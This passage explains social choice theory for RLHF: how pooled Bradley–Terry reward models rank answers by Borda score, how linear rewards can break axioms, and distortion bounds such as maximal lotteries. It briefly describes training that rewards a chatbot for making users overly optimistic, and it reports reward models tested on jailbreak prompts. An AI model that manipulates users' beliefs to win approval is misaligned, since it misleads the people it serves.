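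Suppose an action gives Ann 0.1 more than the alternative and Bob 1 less. The group should reject it at the start, when the weights are equal. Five steps later it should accept it, because Ann's gain now counts for 1.9 against Bob's loss of 1. The state and the actions may be the same both times, so no reward that depends only on them can represent the group's preferences. Pitis proves this impossibility from the expected-utility axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency, which requires the group to rank tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow. The proof also uses two technical conditions, one of which allows people to have any discount factors.

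An agent that keeps its weights fixed can end up with much less than it could have had. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses between work and play every day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing today before working forever is worth 3.20, so the agent plays. It faces the same choice every day after that, so it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00.

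On the second day, the updated weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work now scores 2.70 and playing once more scores 2.68, so the agent works as planned. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective, which records how much that objective's weight has changed.

The remedy is less attractive when the objectives belong to different people. Bob may care as much about his day when it arrives as Ann does about hers, but by then he has almost no influence. Pitis recognises that dynamic consistency lets the first day's preferences govern all later ones, and proposes "historical discounting", in which the influence of the early weights gradually fades. In a version of the work example where the agent slowly comes to value occasional play, one setting of this discounting scores 3.198 out of a possible 3.200, judged by the first day's preferences. The agent still ends up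 playing every ten days, as its later preferences favour.

The problem matters for agents that receive rewards step by step over a long task. It does not arise when a reward model scores a complete answer and each annotator's score already includes the effects they care about, now and later. Giving everyone the same discount factor also solves it, but somebody has to decide how patient everyone should be.

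### Infinitely many trajectories

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a finite set of outcomes and all lotteries over them, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Reinforcement learning can violate both conditions. The outcomes for an agent that never stops are trajectories, endless sequences of states and actions, and even two actions per step produce uncountably many of them. The agent's policies also generate only some of the possible lotteries. For instance, a policy that depends only on the current state cannot randomize once at the start and follow the result forever. When both conditions are dropped, the theorem no longer holds in general.

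Skalse and Abate prove a version that holds when all the individual rewards share one discount factor. If a reward on states and actions ranks every policy as the group does, then some weighted sum of the individual rewards also does. The shared factor helps because every reward's expected total then depends on the same quantities, namely how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less.

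No reward of this kind can therefore represent maximin over expected totals, except when one person is always the worst off. If an agent can help either Ann or Bob at each step, the fairer choice may depend on how much each has already received, which the current state may not record. The result concerns the ranking of all policies. A developer who only wants to make one policy optimal can always find a suitable reward, provided the policy depends only on the current state and does not randomise. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important because training rarely finds the best policy.

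### When annotators disagree about facts

Annotators with identical values can still choose different answers. Suppose two annotators both want a patient to recover. One answer recommends home treatment, which is worth 1 if the illness is mild and 0 otherwise. The other recommends seeing a doctor, which is worth 0.7 either way. The first annotator thinks the illness has a 90% chance of being mild and chooses home treatment, while the second puts the chance at 40% and chooses the doctor. A developer who adds the two annotators' expected utilities gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 for home treatment and 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 for the doctor, and so chooses the doctor.

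When annotators have the same values, adding their expected utilities is equivalent to averaging their beliefs. Here the average probability they assign to the case being mild is 65%, just below the 70% at which home treatment becomes the better choice. If medical records show that 80% of such cases are mild, home treatment is better for both annotators, and they would agree on it if they looked up the figure. Adding more annotators with the same misconceptions would not correct the average.

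Comparisons alone do not show which disagreements come from differing beliefs. A utility of 0.9 for an answer may reflect a 90% chance of something worth 1, or the certainty of something worth 0.9. A developer needs to ask annotators what they expect to happen, or give them the relevant facts before they choose.

Experimental evidence suggests that annotators' beliefs affect their choices. In a study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), participants compared clips of fast and cautious driving to help train a self-driving car. Some had first seen a video of the car driving well, and others had seen it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw the car drive well (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers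 given with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from a group that saw no video. Still, the researchers assigned the videos at random, so the result is hard to explain by differences in values.

Wrong beliefs of this kind can make the trained system worse. Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 if the simulated annotator knew this and −8.45 if the annotator assumed perfect control. When the agent had perfect control, it scored 7.92 if the annotator knew this and 3.47 if the annotator assumed 50% random moves. With 10% random moves, however, an annotator who assumed perfect control produced a better agent than one with correct beliefs. The researchers recommend showing annotators representative examples of the system's current behaviour, because a selective sample would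 manipulate their choices.

*RLHS* (2025) goes further with "hindsight simulation", which shows evaluators a simulated outcome of the user's decision before they give feedback. A user who rates a consultancy chatbot immediately is rating a predicted outcome, so training can reward the chatbot for making users too optimistic. Hindsight simulation in effect replaces each evaluator's own probabilities with the simulator's. This supplies the shared beliefs that Harsanyi's theorem requires, but any error in the simulator then affects everyone's feedback in the same direction.

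## What does a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learn instead?

Even if annotators agree about the facts, share the same β and have utilities comparable on a scale from 0 to 1, pooling their comparisons can rank the worse answer first, as in the earlier example of a 60% majority with a slight preference.

### A minority that cares a lot

Suppose 30% of users value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0. The other 70% value a at 0 and b at 0.2. Let β be 4.6.

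| | 30% of users | 70% of users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a | 1 | 0 | 0.30 on average |
| Utility of b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.14 on average |
| Chance of choosing a over b | 99.0% | 28.5% | 49.6% on average |
| Log-odds of choosing a | +4.60 | −0.92 | +0.74 on average |

Answer a has more than twice the average utility of b, but it wins slightly less than half of the comparisons. The pooled reward model therefore ranks b first.

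The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In the Bradley–Terry model, a user's log-odds of choosing a over b equal β(u(a) − u(b)), so their mean over all users is

β(AvgUtil(a) − AvgUtil(b)) = 4.6 × 0.16 = 0.74.

The sign of this number always shows which answer has the higher average utility. But a developer who pools the comparisons sees only the average of the probabilities, not the individual log-odds. The fitted reward gap is the log-odds of that average, ln(0.4965/0.5035), or about −0.014.

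The two calculations disagree because the logistic curve flattens out. A minority user has five times as much at stake as a majority user, but the minority user's chance of choosing a is 49 points above even, while the majority user's is 21.5 points below. The minority user therefore has only about 2.3 times as much effect on the win rate. This difference isn't enough to outweigh a group more than twice as large.

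For small utility gaps the curve is nearly straight, and the problem disappears. At β = 1, a wins 53% of comparisons and the pooled model ranks it first. The order flips at a β of about 4.46, and at β = 10 a wins only 38%. (At β = 4.6 the result is so close that a developer would need around 80,000 comparisons of this one pair to tell it reliably from a tie.)

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with the same structure. A company trains a chatbot to help with college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, is a minor nuisance to most customers and extremely useful to the rest. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

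A better way of fitting the same data would not solve the problem, because different populations can produce the same win rate. If every user valued b just 0.003 more than a, a would win 49.6% of comparisons, as it does in the 30/70 population, but b really would be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for people who always choose the answer they prefer. Suppose everyone values one answer at 0, and half value the other at 3 and half at −1. Changing those values to 1 and −3 leaves every choice the same but moves the second answer's average from 1 to −1. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) finds that pairwise choices are not enough to identify users' underlying preferences when each user makes a limited number of them, even with infinitely many users.

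### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

With more than two answers, the pooled reward model ranks them by Borda score, which is the share of an answer's comparisons that it wins. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match, using the condition that holds at the maximum of the likelihood.

Consider how the log-likelihood changes as the reward of answer x rises. Each win for x over another answer c contributes 1 − σ(r(x) − r(c)) to the slope, and each loss contributes −σ(r(x) − r(c)). At the maximum the slope is zero. If every pair appears equally often, this means that

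Σ σ(r(x) − r(c)) = Σ (win rate of x against c),

where both sums run over all the other answers. The left side is the total that the model predicts for x, and the right side is the total in the data. So the fitted model gets every answer's total right, whether or not it gets the individual pairs right.

Now suppose r(x) is higher than r(y). The model then predicts that x does better than y against every third answer, and that x beats y more often than not. The predicted total for x is therefore higher, and since predicted and actual totals match, so is its Borda score. If two rewards are equal, the scores are equal too. (An answer that wins every comparison would have an infinite reward, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large rewards, which does not affect the order.)

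They illustrate the result with three groups of users who always choose the answer they prefer:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of users | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of users | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of users | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

In this example, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. Answer x beats each of the others with 60% of the vote and has by far the highest average utility. The pooled model still ranks y first, because y gets 90% of the vote against z, while x gets only 60%.

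| Pair | Win rate in the data | Win rate in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 60% | 46% |
| x against z | 60% | 74% |
| y against z | 90% | 76% |

Every prediction is about 14 points off, but the errors cancel for each answer. For x, for instance, both columns add up to 120.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward function that can give any answer any score, and pairs that appear equally often. The ranking depends on the last assumption. If developers compared x with y twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted model would rank x first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

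In RLHF the pairs usually come from the reference policy, which produces some answers more often than others. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws from that policy, the same argument shows that the reward ranks answers by their win rate against a fresh draw from it. Suppose the policy produces x and y equally often. Then which of them wins depends on how often it produces z, the worst answer, and y comes first only if z makes up more than a quarter of its answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related weakness of Borda scores, that adding similar options can change the winner. A reference policy with many ways of phrasing z could have this effect.

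### When Borda scores agree with average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the pooled reward ranks answers by average utility. They split each user's utility for an answer into the answer's average utility and a personal deviation. The condition is that the deviations are independent across answers and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer.

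The condition suits random noise better than real disagreement. In the 30/70 example, the deviations for a are +0.7 and −0.3, while those for b are only −0.14 and +0.06. Everyone who likes a more than average likes b less than average, so the two sets of deviations are also linked. Pairing a controversial answer with a bland one will generally break the condition in the same way.

When people always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda score reflects its percentile among each user's own utilities, averaged across users. Pooling is therefore another way to put people on a common scale, with equal steps between consecutive ranks. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving less weight to extreme utilities may be an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

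By utilitarian standards, Borda's rule is not always wrong to override a majority, though critics often object to it for doing so. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins seven pairwise votes, blue six and green two, so RLHF favours red although three of the five people put blue first. The paper presents this as counterintuitive. But if each person's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, red has an average of 0.7 and blue only 0.6. Blue is better if its supporters see little difference between red and green, but their rankings don't show how large that difference is.

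The example also shows how annotators can manipulate the result. If blue's three supporters falsely choose green over red, blue wins with six votes to green's five and red's four. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a well-known property of Borda's rule.

The same analysis applies when annotators follow different instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested them on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%.

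To deal with this, they trained a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wider range where the two kinds of annotator disagree. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13.4%, but reduced accuracy in judging helpfulness by about two percentage points. This method penalizes disputed answers but doesn't identify which of them has the higher average utility.

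### How a linear reward can overrule everyone

If a reward function can give any answer any score, pooled training respects unanimous preferences. When everyone prefers x to y, x does at least as well as y against every third answer and wins most of their direct comparisons, so it has the higher Borda score. Real reward models are more restricted because they compute the score from features of the answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. They test it against two axioms:

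- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers x to y, the reward ranks x above y. This is the weak Pareto condition, applied to single answers.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking, and some linear reward produces that ranking, the fitted reward must produce it too.

Fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry likelihood can violate both axioms. Ge and colleagues prove this even when annotators rank every answer without error, and their theorem covers a broad class of other convex loss functions.

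Their counterexample has six answers, in three pairs of near-copies. Suppose, for example, that two of three annotators give feature 1 a weight of 0.25 and feature 2 a weight of 1. The third gives feature 1 a weight of −1 and ignores feature 2.

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Utility for two annotators | Utility for the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | 0.93 |
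| x′ | 1.9 | 1 | 1.475 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −1 | 0.51 |
| y′ | 0.9 | 1 | 1.225 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| z′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three annotators prefer z′ to z, and they split two to one on each of the other 14 pairs. The best-fitting linear reward, with weights of about 0.42 on feature 1 and 0.09 on feature 2, still ranks z above z′.

The reason is easier to see with only x, y and z. Ge and colleagues show that the best rewards then place y exactly halfway between x and z. Feature 2 has the same value for x and y, so a linear reward can achieve this spacing only by giving feature 2 zero weight. Adding the near-copies changes the weights slightly. Comparisons between z′ and z could correct them, but these answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely lowers the likelihood.

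(The published proof gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would put z above z′. Weights of 0.25 and 1 produce the intended ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it establishes the theorem.)

This failure means the fitted reward cannot be a sum of the annotators' utilities with positive weights, because any such sum ranks z′ above z. The fitted reward is roughly 0.09 times the majority's utility minus 0.40 times the third annotator's. Harsanyi's theorem permits negative weights when it assumes only Pareto indifference, but here the negative weight comes from the training procedure.

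A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that a linear reward can violate Pareto optimality with only four answers. They construct similar failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They attribute these failures to disputed comparisons, which penalise large rewards in either direction and so limit how large the model's weights can be overall. Comparisons between very different answers, and kinds of comparison that occur often, have the most influence on which weights are large.

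Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, changing the comparison data can make linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality. The compared answers must all differ by the same amount in feature space, and the directions of those differences must be uniformly distributed. Linear rewards fitted to such data can still violate majority consistency.

Nasipuri and colleagues looked for such violations in real data from group deliberations in which five people each ranked four AI-written statements. A linear Bradley–Terry reward, fitted to 500 questions at a time, reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which searches for a linear reward with few reversals, reduced these to 0.44% and 1.72%, so most of the reversals came from the fitting method, not from the limits of a linear reward.

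The two figures are not equally important to a utilitarian. A majority can prefer the answer with the lower average utility, as in the 30/70 example, but an answer that everyone prefers always has the higher average. Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, though. Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters more when a developer treats a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters.

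### One annotator for each comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates so many axioms. They answer that companies usually pay only one annotator to judge each pair of answers, so every win rate in the data is 0% or 100%.

Under that assumption, an answer that beats all the others has the highest possible Borda score, so it gets the highest reward. If the recorded choices form a consistent ranking of n answers, the first answer has n − 1 wins, the second has n − 2, and so on, so the rewards follow the same order. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, which requires an answer that beats every other one by majority vote to come first.

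These guarantees require exactly one annotator for every possible pair and a reward function that can give any answer any score. They also apply only if the choices produce an overall winner or a consistent ranking. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, all three get the same reward. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three annotators, the probability of such a cycle somewhere in the data approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

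The more serious limitation is that the "majority" on each pair is a single person. In the 30/70 example, the developer would ask one randomly chosen annotator to compare a and b, and the reward would favour whichever one that annotator chose, which is a with probability 49.6% and b with probability 50.4%. A neural reward model also learns from many similar prompts together, so a thousand similar pairs with one judgement each can have much the same effect on it as one pair with a thousand judgements. This brings back the averaging that the assumption was meant to avoid.

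Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behaviour "largely incidental", because it depends on developers' reluctance to pay for more than one judgement per pair. They propose recording only the majority's choice for pairs with several annotators, then fitting the reward model. The fitted model ranks each answer by how many others it beats, a voting method called Copeland's rule. When annotators supply complete rankings, this method satisfies Pareto optimality and all the majority axioms, again assuming an unrestricted reward function.

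In the example with three groups, Copeland's rule chooses x, which has the highest average utility. In the 30/70 example it chooses b, as standard RLHF does. Xiao and colleagues therefore have a good reply to the objection that RLHF ignores majorities, but majority consistency does not guarantee high average utility.

### Mixed populations that fit one Bradley–Terry model

*MiCRo*, by Shen, Yao and colleagues, proves that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when preferences come from a mixture of diverse subgroups. A developer might hope to detect harmful disagreement by checking how well the pooled model fits. If one Bradley–Terry model describes the whole population, the odds of x beating y times the odds of y beating z must equal the odds of x beating z. The population with three groups fails this test badly, since 1.5 × 9 is 13.5 but the actual odds of x beating z are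 1.5.

The 30/70 population is much harder to detect. With only two answers, a single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce any win rate. Adding a third answer that is worth 0 to everyone hardly helps. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a beating b times the odds of b beating the third answer would equal the odds of a beating the third answer. Here the product is 1.835 and the actual odds are 1.833. Few real datasets could reveal such a small difference, so the pooled model would appear to fit almost perfectly while ranking b above a.

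Xiao and colleagues also consider preference matching, where the goal is to produce answers in proportion to people's preferences instead of always choosing a winner. They show that this is possible exactly when one Bradley–Terry model represents the population. With only a and b available, the matching policy gives answer a 49.6% of the time and answer b 50.4%. Its average utility is 0.22, compared with 0.30 for always giving answer a.

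## How much average utility can be lost when only comparisons are seen?

In the 30/70 example, the pooled reward model scores answer b higher, so users get an average utility of 0.14. Answer a would have given them 0.30, which is 2.1 times as much. Distortion is the largest such ratio that any population can produce. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006 to compare voting rules, and Gölz and colleagues adapted it to RLHF.

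Suppose there is no KL limit, so the trained model may put all its probability on any answer. Training then works like a voting rule f, which takes in comparisons and returns a lottery over answers. Its distortion is

dist(f) = sup limsup (max AvgUtil(x) / AvgUtilₙ(f)).

The maximum is over answers x, the limit takes the number of annotators n to infinity, and the supremum is over all populations of users. AvgUtilₙ(f) is the average utility f achieves with n annotators, averaged over the comparisons they might make. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes the benchmark in the numerator as the best fixed lottery that someone with full knowledge of the utilities could choose. The maximum only needs to cover single answers because no lottery has a higher average utility than the best single answer.

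A method with distortion 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. Because n goes to infinity, distortion excludes sampling error. It measures the utility a method loses by seeing only comparisons, a loss that more comparisons would not remove.

### Rankings without errors

Most of the older work on distortion assumes that each voter ranks all m options and never makes a mistake. Rankings cannot put different voters on one scale, so researchers have to normalise the utilities, usually so that each voter's add up to 1 (Shah, 2026, *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*).

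With that convention, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of order m². Plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, achieves it. At least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them gives it a utility of at least 1/m. So the winner's average utility is at least 1/m², while no option can average more than 1.

Other deterministic rules do little better. Suppose there are eleven options and ten equal groups of voters. Each group ranks a different option first, and everyone ranks the eleventh option, x, second. If the rule elects x, the voters may care only about their first choices, which makes x worth nothing to anyone. If the rule elects one group's favourite, that group may value all eleven options equally, at 1/11 each, while every other voter splits their utility equally between their own favourite and x. The elected option then has an average utility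 of 0.009, while x averages 0.459, about 50 times as much. With m options, the ratio in this example is about m²/2. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) confirms that order m² is the exact rate of growth.

Randomising reduces the worst-case loss because the rule no longer makes one particular mistake with certainty. Suppose there are 100 options and ten equal groups with different favourites. Any lottery gives some group's favourite a probability of at most 10%. If that group cares only about its favourite and everyone else is indifferent, the favourite has an average utility of 0.109 and the lottery at most 0.019, a ratio of at least 5.7. With m options and √m such groups, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to √m. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best randomised rules have a distortion of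 order √m.

Under Borda's rule, the ratio of the best option's average utility to the winner's has no finite bound, even with four options. Suppose a third of the voters rank option a first, a third rank b first, a third rank c first, and all of them rank y second. Option y wins two thirds of its comparisons, more than any other, so it has the highest Borda score. If each voter cares only about their first choice, y has an average utility of zero.

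In all these examples, voters split their utility equally among their top few options (or all of them) and give nothing to the rest. Ebadian and colleagues prove that for any set of rankings and any lottery, some population of this form attains the worst ratio. Rankings don't show how many options each voter values, so the worst case uses whichever numbers make the ratio worst.

A separate branch of the field, metric distortion, uses distance to represent how poorly an option suits a voter, so all voters share one scale from the start. The best deterministic rule has distortion 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) proves that a randomised rule can achieve 2.1248, against a lower bound of 2.11264.

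### How random errors help

If the voters in the Borda example make random errors following the Bradley–Terry model with β = ln 99, or about 4.6, they pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99 cases out of 100. One third of the voters favour a and pick it over y almost every time. The other two thirds are indifferent between a and y and choose at random. Option a therefore wins 66% of its comparisons with y, and the same is true of b and c. Option y now has the lowest Borda score instead of the highest.

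In an error-free ranking, indifferent voters must still place one option above the other, and their choice looks the same as a strong preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, indifferent voters choose each option half the time, which shows up in the win rates.

If the probability of choosing x over y rose linearly with the utility gap, the win rate of x over y would equal one half plus a constant times AvgUtil(x) − AvgUtil(y), so x would win a majority exactly when it had the higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues trace this idea to a simpler model from 2011, in which each person votes for one option with a probability equal to their utility for it. The number of votes for an option then estimates its total utility.

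(The errors help only because they are more frequent when the gap is small. A developer could not get the same benefit by flipping a random tenth of the recorded choices, since that would pull every win rate towards one half by the same factor.)

### The linearisation lemma

The logistic curve is not straight, but Gölz and colleagues fit it between straight lines. Write d for the utility gap u(x) − u(y), which lies between −1 and 1 because utilities lie between 0 and 1. The curve is σ(βd), and two slopes matter:

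- T = β/4 is the slope of the tangent at d = 0, where the curve is steepest.
- C = σ(β) − ½ is the slope of the chord from d = 0 to d = 1.

At β = ln 99, T is 1.149 and C is 0.49.

For positive d the curve flattens out as d grows, so it stays below the tangent. For negative d it bends the other way and stays below the chord from d = −1 to d = 0, which also has slope C. So

σ(βd) − ½ ≤ T·d if d ≥ 0, and σ(βd) − ½ ≤ C·d if d < 0.

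Both right-hand sides are at most T·u(x) − C·u(y). In the first case, this replaces −T·u(y) with −C·u(y), which is at least as large because T is at least C and u(y) is not negative. In the second case, it replaces C·u(x) with T·u(x), for the same reason. One inequality now covers every user, and averaging it over the population gives

p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ T·AvgUtil(x) − C·AvgUtil(y),

where p(x ≻ y) is the win rate of x against y. Swapping x and y gives the matching lower bound,

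p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≥ C·AvgUtil(x) − T·AvgUtil(y).

The individual utilities have dropped out, and only averages remain. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side of the first inequality is not negative, so AvgUtil(y) is at most T/C times AvgUtil(x). That ratio is

F(β) = T/C = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

In the 30/70 example, b wins 50.4% of the comparisons at β = 4.6, so by the lemma a is at most 2.35 times as good as b. The actual ratio is 2.14, which is close to this bound.

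### Maximal lotteries

With two answers, majority voting has a distortion of at most F. With three or more, majority votes can form a cycle. In an example from Ghasemi and colleagues, three voters rank the options a > b > c, c > a > b and b > c > a. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

A maximal lottery handles such cycles by randomising. It is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each choose a lottery over the answers, and one answer is drawn from each lottery. The first player's payoff is the win rate of their answer against the other, minus one half, and the second player loses whatever the first gains. Because both players have the same choices, each has an expected payoff of zero when both play optimally. In the cycle above, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third.

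The distortion bound takes three lines. Let π be a maximal lottery and x* the answer with the highest average utility. Since no strategy beats π on average, always playing x* doesn't beat it either, so the average win rate of π against x* is at least one half. Averaging the lemma over the answers that π may produce gives

0 ≤ T·AvgUtil(π) − C·AvgUtil(x*),

and therefore AvgUtil(x*)/AvgUtil(π) ≤ T/C = F(β). The number of answers does not appear in the bound. Nor does a developer need to know β to compute the lottery, because the game uses only the win rates.

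| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | F(β) | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4.6 (ln 99) | 99% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

Gölz and colleagues consider the third row a plausible case and call 2.34 "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". For large β, F is close to β/2, so the guarantee steadily weakens as annotators become more consistent and disappears in the limit of no errors.

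When annotators are careless (low β), however, every win rate is close to one half, and the developer needs many more comparisons to find out which side of one half it is on. The finite-sample version of the theorem subtracts an error term that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of annotators. This term is larger when β is small or when some answers seldom appear in the comparisons.

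Maximal lotteries are also awkward in that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to win, as Ghasemi and colleagues point out. With only a and b available, b loses two to one and gets a probability of zero. When c is added, b gets a probability of one third, although nobody has changed their preference between a and b.

### Populations that leave identical data

Could a cleverer method do better than F? Gölz and colleagues prove that none can if each user supplies only one comparison.

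Their construction has one special answer, a, and a large number of ordinary answers. A minority of users value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority value a at 0 and each ordinary answer at a small amount ε. The share q of the minority is such that a wins exactly half of its comparisons:

q(σ(β) − ½) = (1 − q)(σ(βε) − ½).

The left side is how much the minority raises a's win rate above one half, and the right side is how much the majority lowers it. Two ordinary answers are equally good for every user, so each also wins half of the comparisons between them.

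Take β = ln 99 and ε = 0.1. The minority is then 18.7% of users. Answer a has an average utility of 0.187 and each ordinary answer has 0.081, so a is 2.30 times as good. In general the ratio is

AvgUtil(a)/AvgUtil(ordinary) = (σ(βε) − ½) / (ε(σ(β) − ½)).

As ε shrinks, (σ(βε) − ½)/ε approaches β/4, so the ratio approaches T/C, which is F(β). The lemma's bound is therefore exact. The construction reaches it by using the steepest part of the curve for the majority and the curve's full width for the minority.

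Every comparison in this population is a fair coin flip, and would still be one if a different answer were special. The data therefore don't reveal which answer is a, even with infinitely many users and a known β. Any method gives some answer a probability of at most 1/m, and that answer may be the special one. In that case, with 100 answers in the numerical example, the method's average utility is at most 0.082, for a ratio of 2.27. The ratio approaches F as the number of answers grows and ε shrinks. Picking an answer at random without using the comparisons would do just as well here.

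If each user supplies several comparisons, patterns within one person's choices may reveal answer a. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions that takes. But Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds for any rule that gives at most a 1/m chance to an answer that loses to every other by majority vote. Raising ε slightly makes a lose to every other answer, so such a rule can choose a with probability at most 1/m. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both meet this condition, so they cannot beat F however many comparisons each user makes.

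### Borda's rule and RLHF

A pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, so RLHF without a KL limit produces the answer with the highest score. Any bound for Borda's rule therefore also applies to this form of RLHF.

Let w be the Borda winner, and let μ be the distribution from which the developer draws answers for comparison. Gölz and colleagues apply the lemma twice. The Borda winner wins at least half of its comparisons, since the average Borda score is one half, and so a random opponent is at most F times as good as w. The winner also scores at least as well as x* against the same opponents, which by the lemma means that

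T·AvgUtil(w) − C·AvgUtil(μ) ≥ C·AvgUtil(x*) − T·AvgUtil(μ).

Substituting F·AvgUtil(w) for AvgUtil(μ) gives a distortion of at most F².

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, find a more economical route. They compare w and x* with a baseline answer that is worth nothing to anybody. Against any opponent y, w wins more often than the baseline by at most T·AvgUtil(w), because no part of the curve is steeper than T. The best answer x* wins more often than the baseline by at least C·(AvgUtil(x*) − AvgUtil(y)). When w scores at least as well as x*, the baseline cancels and leaves

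T·AvgUtil(w) ≥ C·(AvgUtil(x*) − AvgUtil(μ)).

Since w also wins at least half of its comparisons,

T·AvgUtil(w) ≥ C·AvgUtil(μ).

Adding the two inequalities eliminates μ and gives 2T·AvgUtil(w) ≥ C·AvgUtil(x*), so the distortion is at most 2F.

The two papers assume different data. Gölz and colleagues have annotators compare pairs of answers drawn independently from μ, which may favour some answers. Alipour and Goyal have each voter rank all the answers, with errors that follow the Plackett–Luce model, so every pair appears equally often. But they note that their proof also works when some answers appear more often than others, so 2F applies in both settings.

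| β | F | Borda's distortion is at least | F² | 2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 4.6 (ln 99) | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.00 | 10.00 |

The newer bound improves on F² only when F exceeds 2, which happens when β is above about 3.8. For noisier annotators, F² is still the better guarantee. At β = 4.6, the worst case for RLHF without a KL limit is between 3.15 and 4.69.

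The lower bounds in the table come from a formula by Gölz and colleagues and depend on unequal sampling. The following population, adapted from their construction, shows how this works at β = ln 99.

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 66% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.264 | 0.190 | 0.089 |

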